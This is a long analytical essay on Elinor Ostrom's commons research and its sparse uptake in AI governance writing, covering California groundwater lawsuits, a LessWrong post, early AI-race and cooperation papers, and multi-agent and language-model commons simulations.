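If the two rulings were equally likely, the landowners could expect 8,000 from a trial, so they did better by sharing the cut. The cities and companies could expect 14,000. By settling they gave up 800 on average, but they avoided the risk of losing 8,000 and the expense of a long trial. Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed a proportional agreement. It helped that one lawyer represented 16 of them. One of the two holdouts signed later, and in 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on the other as well.

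West Basin, on the coast, was harder. Three producers started the lawsuit in 1945, it grew to around 500 parties, and the final trial came 16 years later. The number of parties slightly overstates the difficulty, because 19 producers pumped about 85% of the water. The court's expert put the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet, but pumping had reached 90,000 by 1952. Even people who favoured a shared cut would not accept losing two-thirds of their water. A committee of six lawyers and five engineers proposed reducing pumping to 1949 levels, about 64,000 acre-feet.

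Under the committee's contract, nobody who signed had to cut back until producers holding 80% of the rights had signed and the court had approved. The signers' share passed 80% in November 1954. A similar condition would have helped the fish farmers in Alexander's lake. If no farmer has to run a filter until 800 of the 1,000 have signed, each signer earns at least $500 a month instead of nothing, and nobody risks paying for a filter alone.

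But a farmer would still do better as one of the 200 outside the pact, who would earn $800. In West Basin, the city of Hawthorne made that choice and refused to sign. By 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet more than its allotted share. It saved at least $100,000 during the interim agreement, while nearby wells suffered. Its excess was about 3.5% of the total allotment, so the others could tolerate it until 1961, when the court's judgment bound Hawthorne too. Hawthorne appealed, lost and complied.

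### Pricing an institution like a dam

Sustrik proposed thinking of a new set of rules as an infrastructure project, like a dam. He joked that Alexander makes coordination sound like a job for an exorcist, whereas Ostrom makes it look no more exotic than "hiring a couple of lawyers and an accountant". Ostrom had already done this kind of accounting in her book. Using estimates by her former student William Blomquist, she spread the $3 million cost of the West Basin lawsuit over 50 years, as one would for a large physical facility, and got $2.50 a year for each acre-foot of water rights. Simple division gives 94 cents, so her figure probably includes interest.

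Sustrik copied these numbers correctly, but they cover only part of the cost. The 1961 judgment left the pumpers with rights to 64,065 acre-feet, more than twice the safe yield. To close the gap, they had already campaigned for a new public district that could tax pumping and buy water to refill the basin and keep seawater out. Voters approved it in 1959. Ostrom put the full cost of managing West Basin in 1985 at $77.40 per acre-foot pumped. The lawsuit accounted for $2.50 of this and monitoring for $2.40, together less than a tenth.

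The rules still compare well with a dam. With management, water in West Basin cost an average of about $236 per acre-foot, while Ostrom gave an estimate of $739 if imported water had replaced all the groundwater. She also wrote that the lawsuit cost a tenth as much as replacing the basin's storage, but her earlier figure for that replacement, $3.01 billion, is about a thousand times the cost of the lawsuit.

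Neighboring Central Basin was larger and had around 750 well owners, yet its lawsuit cost an estimated $450,000 and took four years. Sustrik credited what its users had learned from West Basin. They had watched the earlier case closely, agreed on the kind of settlement they wanted before going to court, and hired a private engineering firm to collect most of the facts. But their task was also easier because they needed to cut pumping by only 20%, and they had better records because a 1955 state law required larger pumpers to report how much they took. Experience may therefore explain only part of the saving.

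### Failure in San Bernardino

The same legal method failed in San Bernardino County, which is larger than nine American states and has 15 groundwater basins. In 1966 the Mojave Water Agency went to court to settle water rights across the region. It hired James Krieger, a lawyer who had worked on the West and Central Basin cases. He and the agency's staff treated the region as one overdrawn basin, although the state had reported in 1964 that two large parts of it were not overdrawn. They tried to settle with the larger pumpers, but nobody set up an association where everyone could discuss the problem. Opponents forced several recall elections, the lawsuit stopped in 1974, and nobody had limited pumping by the time Ostrom published her book.

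Sustrik thought the real cause was that officials had imposed the West Basin model without much discussion. Ostrom also noted the missing associations, but gave more weight to the region's size and variety and the attempt to solve many different problems through one agency. The case cannot separate these causes, because the place with no forum was also the largest and most complicated.

Sustrik also wondered whether the same rules might succeed if people had argued them out together and fail if they hadn't, and he wished for experiments to test this. Ostrom had already partly answered the question by comparing groups with and without discussion in the laboratory.

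### Self-governance with a court's help

In Sustrik's list of the design principles, the seventh reads "No external meddling (e.g. by the government)." Ostrom's version was narrower. She wanted governments to respect users' right to organise, and governments were heavily involved in her California cases. State engineers supplied the facts, and judges bound the holdouts, including Hawthorne, which could otherwise have gone on pumping. The legislature created the legal form for the new district, and California paid a third of the cost of monitoring the agreements.

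Whether this still counts as self-governance depends on who wrote the rules. In *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, Blomquist and Ostrom (1985) described West Basin as a middle ground between a purely private arrangement and one imposed from outside. The pumpers designed the limits and used public institutions to enforce them. Blomquist and Ostrom compared this with a model by two economists, Lewis and Cowens, in which fishers cooperate without any institutions, but only if five demanding conditions hold. In West Basin, institutions came close enough to meeting each of them.

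| Condition | In the fishery model | In West Basin |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Everyone already knows the stock and the catch | Engineers investigated the basin and past pumping |
| Communication | Instant and free | Pumpers founded an association |
| Fair shares | All the fishers are identical | Dues and cuts depended on each pumper's use |
| Enforcement | One breach makes everyone overfish for good | Courts could enforce the contract |
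| Monitoring | Perfect and free | A state official reported everyone's pumping each year |

This supports Sustrik's case against simple games better than most of his own examples do. It also shows that an AI agreement would need a way to enforce its terms and bind holdouts. Competition law might hinder an agreement between companies in one country, but those companies have courts that could enforce a contract and a legislature that could bind a holdout, which rival states usually lack.

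Sustrik knew that California had working courts, little corruption and plenty of trust. To show that people can manage with less, he retold Ostrom's account of Gal Oya, an irrigation project in Sri Lanka where farmers distrusted one another and the officials, and some spoke of past murders over water. Outsiders sent organisers, mostly graduates from farming families, who had six weeks' training. The organisers brought no set plan and began by helping small groups with jobs such as mending a gate or clearing a channel. Within months, Sinhalese and Tamil farmers were clearing channels that nobody had maintained for years. Gal Oya shows that a project can start without much trust, but outsiders had to start it, and the farmers already shared canals.

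### Markets, fishing nets and despair

Sustrik's most ambitious addition to Ostrom was a comparison with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices combine scattered knowledge that no planner could collect. Sustrik thought institutions that develop locally do the same, turning countless small details into efficient rules. Yet Vlad Tarko, in *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules*, calls commons the main counter-example to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that self-interest in markets leads to efficient results. Buyers and sellers can respond to a price without meeting, but the West Basin pumpers needed an official investigation, a weekly newsletter whose motto began "let there be no surprises", and years of committee meetings.

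Sustrik's example shows the limits of the comparison. Sustrik used Mawelle, a Sri Lankan fishing village, to show how closely local rules can fit a place. Crews there haul in huge nets from the beach, and an intricate rota sets whose net goes out, when and from which side. The rota takes account of the weather, early-morning prices and the labour of preparing a net.

Ostrom put Mawelle in her chapter on failures and fragile cases. Between 20 and 30 nets would have made the best use of the beach, but by 1971 the villagers owned about 100, and the average net went out seven times that year. A 1933 law had capped the number, but local faction leaders used their political connections to get more nets registered. The rota shared out turns fairly, but profits dwindled because the fishers could not keep new nets out.

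Sustrik made his second main claim most clearly in a later comment on his post. He thought Alexander and Yudkowsky introduced the subject well but did not convey how complicated real coordination problems are, so readers pictured a simple game and despaired of escaping it. This criticism is fair to the fish-farm story but less convincing for Alexander's rats or for AI, because an outsider might win those contests outright, whereas Hawthorne could never have won West Basin.

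Sustrik also saw no reason why commons problems should be easier to solve than other bad equilibria, and he suggested that people who fail should try again. But the West Basin pumpers could keep trying for 16 years because salt water advanced slowly. Bostrom feared that a race to superintelligence might not leave time for repeated attempts.

### How LessWrong received the post

A moderator promoted the post to LessWrong's curated selection and praised it for applying the site's abstract ideas to real systems. The moderator also wanted more context on Ostrom's book, and asked how accurate it was likely to be and whether other people on the site should read it. It was Ostrom's best-known book, and she had won the Nobel Prize nine years earlier, so these questions suggest that even some of the people running the site were unfamiliar with her. One reader was surprised that such a good post had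 attracted so few comments.

Readers later nominated the post for the site's review of the best posts of 2018. In the final vote it scored 60 points and came joint 27th of 75, while the winner, an essay on AI called "Embedded Agents", scored 209. Among voters who used the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research on AI safety, it came joint 36th. The organisers trusted the main ranking only to within about ten places, so the lower rank is weak evidence that AI researchers valued the post less. The post was also among the 41 top-voted essays in a printed collection, which Ben Pace announced in *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order*. He and his colleagues put it in the volume on coordination, which was separate from the one on AI alignment.

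One reviewer welcomed the case studies but doubted the contrast between institutions that grow naturally and those that do not, since all institutions grew somehow. The reviewer also noticed that every example was fairly small. In the Philippine irrigation systems, officials receive land at the far end of the canal as payment, so their own crops fail if they let the water run out before it gets there. The reviewer asked what the equivalent would be for global warming or an arms race between countries. This is hard to answer because the arrangement relies on an association that can appoint officials and choose where their land lies, and rival powers would first have to create one.

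Sustrik's post does not mention AI, but he suggested that it might matter to effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and time, because paying to fix a coordination failure could be a cheap way to help. The post's page lists six others that link to it, dated from August 2018 to November 2025, and none has a title about AI risk. The links include one in a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post about Bangladesh and one in a 2022 comment on a post about ideal governance for companies and countries. AI writers may have used the post without linking to it, but there is no sign that it changed how they discussed races. The post gave LessWrong's regular readers a clear and entertaining summary of Ostrom's work, so unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for her absence from what they wrote afterwards.

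## AI governance papers on collective action, 2018 to 2021

While Sustrik was introducing Ostrom to LessWrong, AI governance was becoming a profession. Bostrom's institute in Oxford housed a Centre for the Governance of AI, and the AI company OpenAI employed researchers who wrote about policy. The centre's annual report, GovAI (2018), described the field as "in its infancy". The field's first researchers had to choose which older subjects to learn from, and some of those choices can be seen in their citations.

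### What the early papers cited

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda for the field. As the centre's director, he was well placed to shape what others read. He grouped the questions under technical possibilities, politics and ideal institutions, and compared the work to planning a city. Planners need to know the price and strength of steel, what developers and residents want, and what the best city would look like.

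Dafoe described the main dangers as negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. One was the erosion of values by competition, in which each party must repeatedly choose between what it cares about and staying competitive. Alexander had called this a multipolar trap.

Dafoe considered norms, agreements, treaties and institutions as ways to avoid or end a race. He guessed that states would cooperate more readily if they saw a great deal at stake, already trusted each other, agreed on what a deal should contain and could easily verify compliance, and if cheating would do little harm and bring little gain. AI looked unpromising on all but the first two conditions. He was more hopeful about those because states might come to fear extinction, and China and the West then had a fairly cooperative relationship by the standards of past arms races.

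Dafoe also sketched four kinds of international body. The weakest would set safety standards. A stronger one would also rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does. The third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would control the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. All four place an outside body over the developers. He also suggested studying why private companies' attempts to govern themselves across borders had succeeded or failed, but only in a footnote.

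Dafoe urged researchers to learn from political scientists and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance", but his agenda does not cite Ostrom. The table shows whether three early works cite her or four other well-known writers on cooperation. One of those writers, the economist Mancur Olson, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to provide what would benefit all their members unless someone compels the members or rewards them separately.

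| Work | Hardin | Olson | Axelrod | Schelling | Ostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe, 2018 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | No | No | No | No | No |

The last of these works, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), is by two computer scientists and is mainly for AI researchers. It examines 29 lines of technical research that might reduce the risk of human extinction. Its more than 200 references include Rousseau's *The Social Contract*, several studies of groupthink and patents for shutting down computers. Two others are about how the volunteer engineers who write internet standards reach "rough consensus", a modern case of self-governance. The reference closest to research on shared resources is a 1997 article that treats cuts in ozone-destroying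 chemicals as a public good.

These writers did not cite Hardin or Olson, so a preference for Hardin's pessimism or Olson's theory does not explain why they passed over Ostrom. They drew mostly on other subjects. Dafoe looked to nuclear weapons, arms control and patent races, and cited the model by Armstrong and colleagues on the dangers of an AI race. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) also cited that model in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They cited Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* and an earlier paper by Bostrom on how competition can push societies in directions nobody wants. The new profession had therefore inherited part of its account of coordination failure from its own circle, and Alexander's blog essay did not mention Ostrom either.

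### Five factors that help companies cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield of OpenAI, deals more directly with collective action than any other paper in the table. It starts from ordinary product safety. A carmaker has good reasons to fit reliable brakes, because customers avoid dangerous cars, injured people sue and regulators set standards. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker for AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and its developers may not know either. Many of the people it harms never bought it, such as a defendant whom a court's biased software wrongly rates as dangerous. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

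Competition makes this worse through the spiral of safety cuts that Armstrong and colleagues had described. If all the companies cut testing by a similar amount, each keeps about the same position in the race but has a more dangerous product.

The argument holds only if being first brings a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues admitted that it might not, since a company that waits can learn from the leader's research and from the market's response. Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain from speed too, don't race to the bottom. They thought the most plausible answer was that law, regulation and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for their sellers.

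They then reduced a company's choice to a calculation. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival cooperating, which here means keeping up an acceptable level of spending on safety. The company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival cooperates and *d* if neither does. It should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of their five factors changes one term.

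| Factor | What changes | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies show one another how they work |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Shared research makes safety cheaper for a company that is careful alone |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | Courts or regulators penalise companies that cut corners |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Companies recognise how badly a race could end |

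In Ostrom's herder game, a herder gets *a* = 10 if he and his neighbour both hold back, *b* = −1 if only he does, *c* = 11 if only his neighbour does, and *d* = 0 if neither does. With these payoffs, he loses one unit by holding back however likely he thinks it is (*p*) that his neighbour will hold back, so more trust makes no difference. If he would also lose 2 units in reputation by exploiting a neighbour who held back, *c* falls to 9, and holding back becomes the better choice when *p* is above 50%. If the loss from holding back alone also shrinks from 1 to 0.5, *p* only needs to be above a third.

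Ostrom's experiments with unenforced promises give some reason to expect more cooperation than this formula predicts. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their one-shot examples probably make the problem look harder than it is, since a real race would involve many interactions. The exception, they wrote, was very rapid progress, which might leave companies with something close to a single round.

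### Monitoring and industry self-regulation

Askell and colleagues' practical proposals come closer to Ostrom's findings than their theory does. Where no regulation exists, they wanted companies to show one another that they were following shared norms. A company could explain its decisions about what to release, admit visitors to its laboratory or pay outsiders to find faults. They recommended increasing openness gradually, so that nobody could gain much by cheating at any one step. They also favored some forgiveness, because a single misunderstanding could otherwise lead to escalating distrust. Ostrom had found similar tolerance in communities that imposed small fines for first offenses, but Askell and colleagues took the idea from Axelrod's work on repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

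Askell and colleagues compared self-regulation in two American industries. Chemical companies had a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear operators had the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor the scheme and back it with meaningful sanctions. The nuclear scheme resembles West Basin more than Alanya because it relies on public enforcement. It may be hard to copy for AI, because a nuclear plant cannot move abroad to escape its regulator.

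AI is also harder to monitor than water. A farmer can see that his neighbour has left a gate open, but a visitor to an AI laboratory may not recognise an unsafe model. Askell and colleagues wrote that existing ways of measuring the harm an AI system might do were extremely limited. AI companies would have to develop better ones before they could monitor each other as Ostrom's farmers did.

Askell and colleagues also paid less attention than Ostrom to who makes the rules. They mostly asked what would change a company's incentives and beliefs, and suggested measures such as public praise and criticism, legal penalties, and early access to the newest computing power for companies that behave well. Ostrom also asked who could change the rules and who settled disputes over their meaning. Askell and colleagues saw that companies might disagree about whether one of them had kept a vague promise,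 but they left the role of courts and standards bodies for later research.

One of their notes comes very close to Ostrom's subject. It cites *Managing local commons*, a 1993 article by the economist Paul Seabright, for the idea that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, where each hunter prefers to help catch the stag as long as he expects the others to help too. At least one of the three had presumably looked at an article on how people manage shared resources, but they used its game theory without going on to the field evidence. Unfamiliarity with the whole subject is therefore a weaker explanation for this paper than for the earlier ones.

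### De Neufville and Baum's review

In *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) compared the literature on AI with older work on collective action. They found the AI literature sizable but "generally poorly grounded in the broader social science study of collective action". The citations in the three early papers fit this judgement, though that is a small sample.

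Robert de Neufville was the communications director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and a "superforecaster" for the company Good Judgment. His co-author, Seth Baum, directed the institute, which had already published a paper on what other global risks could teach people working on AI. They were used to comparing AI with other dangers, which may be why they noticed what the AI literature had left out.

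De Neufville and Baum's paper is partly an introduction to the subject. It separates cases in which people's interests largely agree from those in which they conflict. Developers choosing a common software platform, for example, mainly need to know what the others will choose, since nobody gains by being the only user of a different one. De Neufville and Baum think races to develop AI are not always harmful and might bring useful AI sooner, but become dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with the general interest in safety.

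The primer also classifies problems by whether they depend on one party's effort or on contributions from many, and by the type of good involved. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. These two properties give four types of good.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
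|---|---|---|
| Easy to exclude people | Private good, such as a computer chip | Toll good, such as a safety test that only subscribers may use |
| Hard to exclude people | Common-pool resource, such as a fishery | Public good, such as published safety research |

In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, de Neufville (2021) explained that private and group interests are usually easiest to reconcile over toll goods. Unlike common-pool resources, toll goods can be withheld from people who don't pay, and the people who do pay don't use them up.

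Ostrom had helped develop this way of sorting goods. In her Nobel lecture, she recalled that she and her husband, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, had added common-pool resources to the economists' list in the 1970s. They also treated both properties as matters of degree, which suits AI because a company can keep a model secret for a while, but thieves or former employees may eventually spread it.

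De Neufville and Baum considered three kinds of solution: government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation. Ostrom spent her career studying the third, which Hardin had left out. The abstract and published summaries do not mention her, though short summaries seldom name their sources. One of those summaries, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that no single type is likely to solve every problem and that a mix at different scales may work better, which is close to polycentric governance. De Neufville and Baum left the detailed design of such a mix to later work.

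### Whether an AI race is a commons

This way of sorting goods makes it possible to test another explanation for Ostrom's absence, which is that an AI race is not a commons, so people writing about races had no obvious reason to consult an expert on commons.

An AI race uses up chips and engineers' time, but these are private goods because sellers and employers can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. First place is a prize, since only one developer can win it and the winner may be able to keep the rewards. Safety from a global AI catastrophe is a public good because one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's and nobody can be excluded from it. Dafoe similarly called the dangers of a race "global public bads". On this analysis, the competitors in an AI race neglect a public good while pursuing a prize, but they don't deplete a shared resource.

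In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a working AI is a public good when enmity, *e*, is zero, because a team gains as much from a rival's success as from its own. When *e* is 1, only the winner benefits. Teams cut corners on safety because they gain more from winning than from a rival's win, so agreeing to share the prize should make them safer. Askell and colleagues suggested in a note that agreements to distribute the economic gains could help.

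A small extension of the model shows how much. Take two teams that do not know their capabilities, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1. Without sharing, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. Now suppose the winner must give the loser a share *t* of the prize. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth *s*(1 − *t*) and losing is worth *st*, so it gains ε*s*(1 − 2*t*). But it would have won anyway half the time, and in those cases the cut costs it ε(1 − *t*). The gain and the expected loss are equal when

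*s* = (1 − *t*) / (2(1 − 2*t*)).

If the winner gives up a quarter of the prize, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk halves to 25%. If it gives up a third, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. This works only if the winner keeps its promise, and a share of the money might not satisfy a government that fears domination by its rival. Sharing the prize is a remedy for a contest, so someone who thought only of overgrazing might not look for it.

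The number of parties whose effort counts also matters. When farmers each clear part of a canal, their work adds up, so one lazy farmer does limited harm. Safety from catastrophe, however, may depend mostly on the least careful developer. Suppose four laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster and a fifth has a 20% chance. The total risk is about 23%. Making the four careful laboratories perfectly safe would reduce it only to 20%, while halving the careless one's risk would reduce it to about 14%. A rule requiring the same extra effort from everybody would not account for this difference, whereas Ostrom's principle of fitting rules to local conditions allows for it.

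Some AI problems look more like a commons. One is declining trust in online sources, which worried Askell and colleagues. Every convincing fake makes people a little less willing to believe genuine messages, and fakers are hard to keep out. Trust can also recover if deception becomes rarer, much as a fishery recovers when boats catch less.

Critch and Krueger described a slower danger that they called "AI pollution". Many developers might release algorithms and hardware that are harmless separately but together make possible a destructive AI that nobody can stop. They compared this to carbon emissions, which people have local reasons to keep producing despite the combined harm. Each release would use up part of a shared margin of safety. They called for trusted assessments of what the publicly available pieces could do together. Engineers in West Basin did something similar when they measured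 how much water the pumpers could safely take. The engineers had records of rainfall and past pumping, whereas nobody knows how large the margin is for AI.

The objection is largely right about the race itself, but it explains little about who cited whom. It applies equally to Hardin, yet Armstrong and colleagues cited him in the later version of their race model, which they would have had no reason to do if they had rejected the comparison with a commons. Dafoe cited neither Hardin nor Ostrom, and neither did Critch and Krueger, which fits the objection better. But if they had avoided work on commons because they saw safety as a public good, they would naturally have cited Olson, and they didn't.

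Ostrom's evidence was also broader than the objection implies. In 1990 she distinguished between keeping users from taking too much and getting them to build and maintain shared works such as irrigation canals. Monitoring and rule-making raise the second problem, because even users who don't contribute benefit from them. AI developers would face the same problem if they had to pay for inspectors or safety tests.

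Ostrom's findings about boundaries need the most revision to apply to AI. The Swiss village of Törbel kept outsiders off its pasture because every extra cow left less grass for the others. Developers with a safety agreement have an interest in bringing outsiders in, since a new member does not reduce anyone else's safety, while a developer who stays outside may endanger them all.

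## Ostrom's work in multi-agent learning research since 2017

Researchers writing about AI governance could have found Ostrom's work cited within their own field. A year before Dafoe published his agenda, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind simulated a commons in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Ostrom wrote or co-wrote ten of the paper's 38 references, which also include Hardin's essay. The researchers worked on multi-agent learning, in which several programs learn at once and each has to adapt to what the others are learning. Two of the researchers, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, later co-wrote other papers that cite Ostrom.

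### An orchard that agents could ruin

The agents in the study were neural networks that moved around a grid collecting apples. They learned through reinforcement learning, which means they moved at random at first and gradually came to repeat the actions that earned them reward. Each agent's reward depended only on the apples it collected itself.

The chance of an apple growing back on an empty spot depended on how many apples were left within two squares of it. At each step the chance was 10% with more than four apples, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a bare patch stayed bare until the episode ended after 1,000 steps and the map reset. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing it brought no direct reward, and its only drawback was the time spent chasing and aiming.

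An agent's own score reveals little about how its group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures. Efficiency was the group's total reward per step, and equality was high when agents earned similar amounts. Peace was the average number of agents in play rather than in time-out. Sustainability was the average step at which agents collected their apples. A group that harvests steadily for 1,000 steps scores about 500, while one that strips the map by step 500 scores 250 or less.

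For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were too clumsy to do much harm. They moved at random and ate the apples they came across, and the apples grew back. Then they learned to head for the densest patches and harvest as fast as they could. All of them became better at harvesting but ended up with fewer apples. At the worst point, the map was bare about halfway through an episode, and agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

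The recovery began after about 1,500 episodes. Agents learned to fire the time-out beam at rivals when apples were scarce, and later when apples were plentiful too. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels. Agents in time-out could not eat, so the fighting meant fewer were harvesting at any moment, though no agent was trying to protect the apples. When the researchers removed the beam, the agents depleted the apples much more often.

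In another experiment, only one of 12 agents had the beam. That agent took over part of the map, kept the others out and harvested its territory sustainably, while the other 11 stripped most of the rest. The armed agent ended up with more apples than they did. This outcome is closer to Hardin's remedy of private property than to what Ostrom found at Törbel or Alanya. The fishers of Alanya also divided up space, but they took turns at the good sites.

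The peace was violent and unequal. On maps where walls left each region with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the reward for a long time. Where one region was also more fertile than the others, the other agents never caught up. By late in training, firing the beam had also become a trap. An agent always did better by firing, whatever the others did, but the group earned most when seven agents did not fire.

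Several of the study's ideas come from Ostrom, including the distinction between a stock and the flow it yields, and her emphasis on where and when people harvest. The game resembles experiments she ran with Marco Janssen and others, in which people steered figures around a screen to gather a shared resource. Participants often cooperated by dividing the area into territories. In one version they could also pay to fine one another. The DeepMind researchers replaced these fines with the beam.

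"A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation" (2017) acknowledges that people who organise a commons bargain, build consensus and take disputes to local officials, whereas "the agents in our model can't do anything like that." It suggests that trial and error alone might sometimes be enough. But these agents could start again after ruining the map because it reset after every episode. The agents kept ruining it for about 600 episodes before their results improved, and neither fishers nor AI developers can count on a reset.

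### Silly rules and practice at punishing

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, turned from harvesting to enforcement. The four authors included Leibo and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who also had a post at OpenAI. The paper cites *Governing the Commons* once, for the idea that punishment by people other than the victims may be essential to managing local resources.

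In their simulation, eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours. One colour was poisonous, but its effect appeared only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. Agents had great difficulty connecting the harm with its cause. In groups with no rule against the poisonous berry, they never learned to avoid it.

Other groups had a taboo. An agent that ate the forbidden berry appeared in a different colour to the others, who could then punish it. The punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had broken the taboo, the punisher collected those 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Törbel's official, who kept half of each fine, had a similar incentive. Punishing an innocent agent earned nothing, so the two agents lost a total of 55 points.

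A third set of groups had this rule and a pointless one, which forbade a harmless berry. They learned to avoid poison better than groups with only the useful rule. Late in training they also ate fewer forbidden berries, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some groups with a single rule went back to punishing innocent agents, which the groups with two rules did not do. Köster and colleagues thought the extra rule helped because it gave agents more practice at punishing. But the pointless rule also had a downside, and it raised the group's total earnings only in the middle stages of learning.

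The finding suggests that AI agreements may be hard to enforce if inspectors only look for rare and catastrophic violations, because the inspectors get little practice and nobody else can tell whether enforcement works. Frequent minor duties, such as filing a test report on time, might help with both problems. That is an extrapolation from simulated agents picking berries, though. The researchers also wrote the taboos and built in the reward for enforcing them, so the experiment leaves out how a group sets up its own rules and enforcement, which is the part of self-governance that interested Ostrom most.

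Hadfield supplied much of the theory. In earlier work with the political scientist Barry Weingast, she had described a legal order as a shared way of classifying conduct as acceptable or punishable, with some means of enforcement. The enforcement need not come from a state; in medieval Iceland, for example, an official declared the law but private people had to enforce it. This is close to Ostrom's account of users policing one another. Hadfield's 2019 paper with Askell and Brundage on cooperation between AI companies does not cite Ostrom, but the berry paper a year later does, which suggests that citations depended partly on which literature the co-authors were writing for.

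### Dafoe meets Ostrom

Similarly, Allan Dafoe's 2018 governance agenda omitted Ostrom, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites her 1998 article on collective action and her 2000 article on how social norms evolve. It does not cite *Governing the Commons*. Six of Dafoe's seven co-authors, including Leibo and Graepel, worked only at DeepMind, and they may well be why the paper cites her.

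"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (Dafoe et al., 2020) proposed a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field would study how to understand other parties, communicate with them, make believable commitments and build institutions. The 2013 race model had no communication, commitments or institutions. Dafoe and colleagues cited Ostrom mainly when discussing institutions. They cited her for the points that institutions may emerge through trial and error before anyone formalises them, and that people can organise themselves around norms without a central authority.

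"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (December 2020) mentions Ostrom only briefly, among a very large number of references, and says little about boundaries, monitors or graduated penalties. But Allan Dafoe, who had already written the best-known agenda for AI governance, co-wrote the paper, so unfamiliarity cannot explain her absence from anything he wrote afterward.

### Language models at the lake

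The agents of 2017 and 2020 could not talk. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, share a resource. Their simulation, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), has versions about fishing, grazing and pollution.

*Social Priors* (2026) describes the fishery as a 12-month game in which five agents start with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see the results and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons. The group can sustain a catch of 50 tons a month, which is 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they catch the last of it.

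Only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, and most of the failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences, according to a summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the results, including the advantage of larger models. Piatti and colleagues also found that agents cooperated more when a prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone took too much. The early language models seem to have needed help working out the effects of overuse, unlike the people in Robert Moir's experiment, who needed promises from one another.

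Later models can do the arithmetic but still do not cooperate reliably. In *CoopEval* (2026), Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. Researchers therefore began to add the kinds of institutions Ostrom had studied.

#### Inspections and votes

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues explicitly based the simulation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) on Ostrom's design principles. They did not tell the agents how their harvests would affect later rounds. In each round, agents harvested, could punish others by giving up some of their own payoff, and saw how well some of their peers were doing. Each agent then proposed a rule for the group, and all of them voted on the proposals.

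The researchers first tested the design on ten simple programs that followed fixed formulas. Cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment at round 15. They then replaced the programs with language models, and models from different developers varied systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

Two features limit this as a test of Ostrom's ideas. Gupta and colleagues listed graduated sanctions among her principles, but their equations give every offender the same penalty. They also replaced discussion with a proposal and a vote, because long conversations among many agents are expensive to run. Face-to-face talk worked better than fines in Ostrom's experiments, so they left out what was probably the most effective part of her approach.

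#### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) kept the discussion and added elections. Candidates wrote plans for managing the resource, and the other agents voted. The winner's plan guided the group, though each agent still chose its own catch. The researchers, who include Leibo, relate this design to Ostrom's eight principles. They ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

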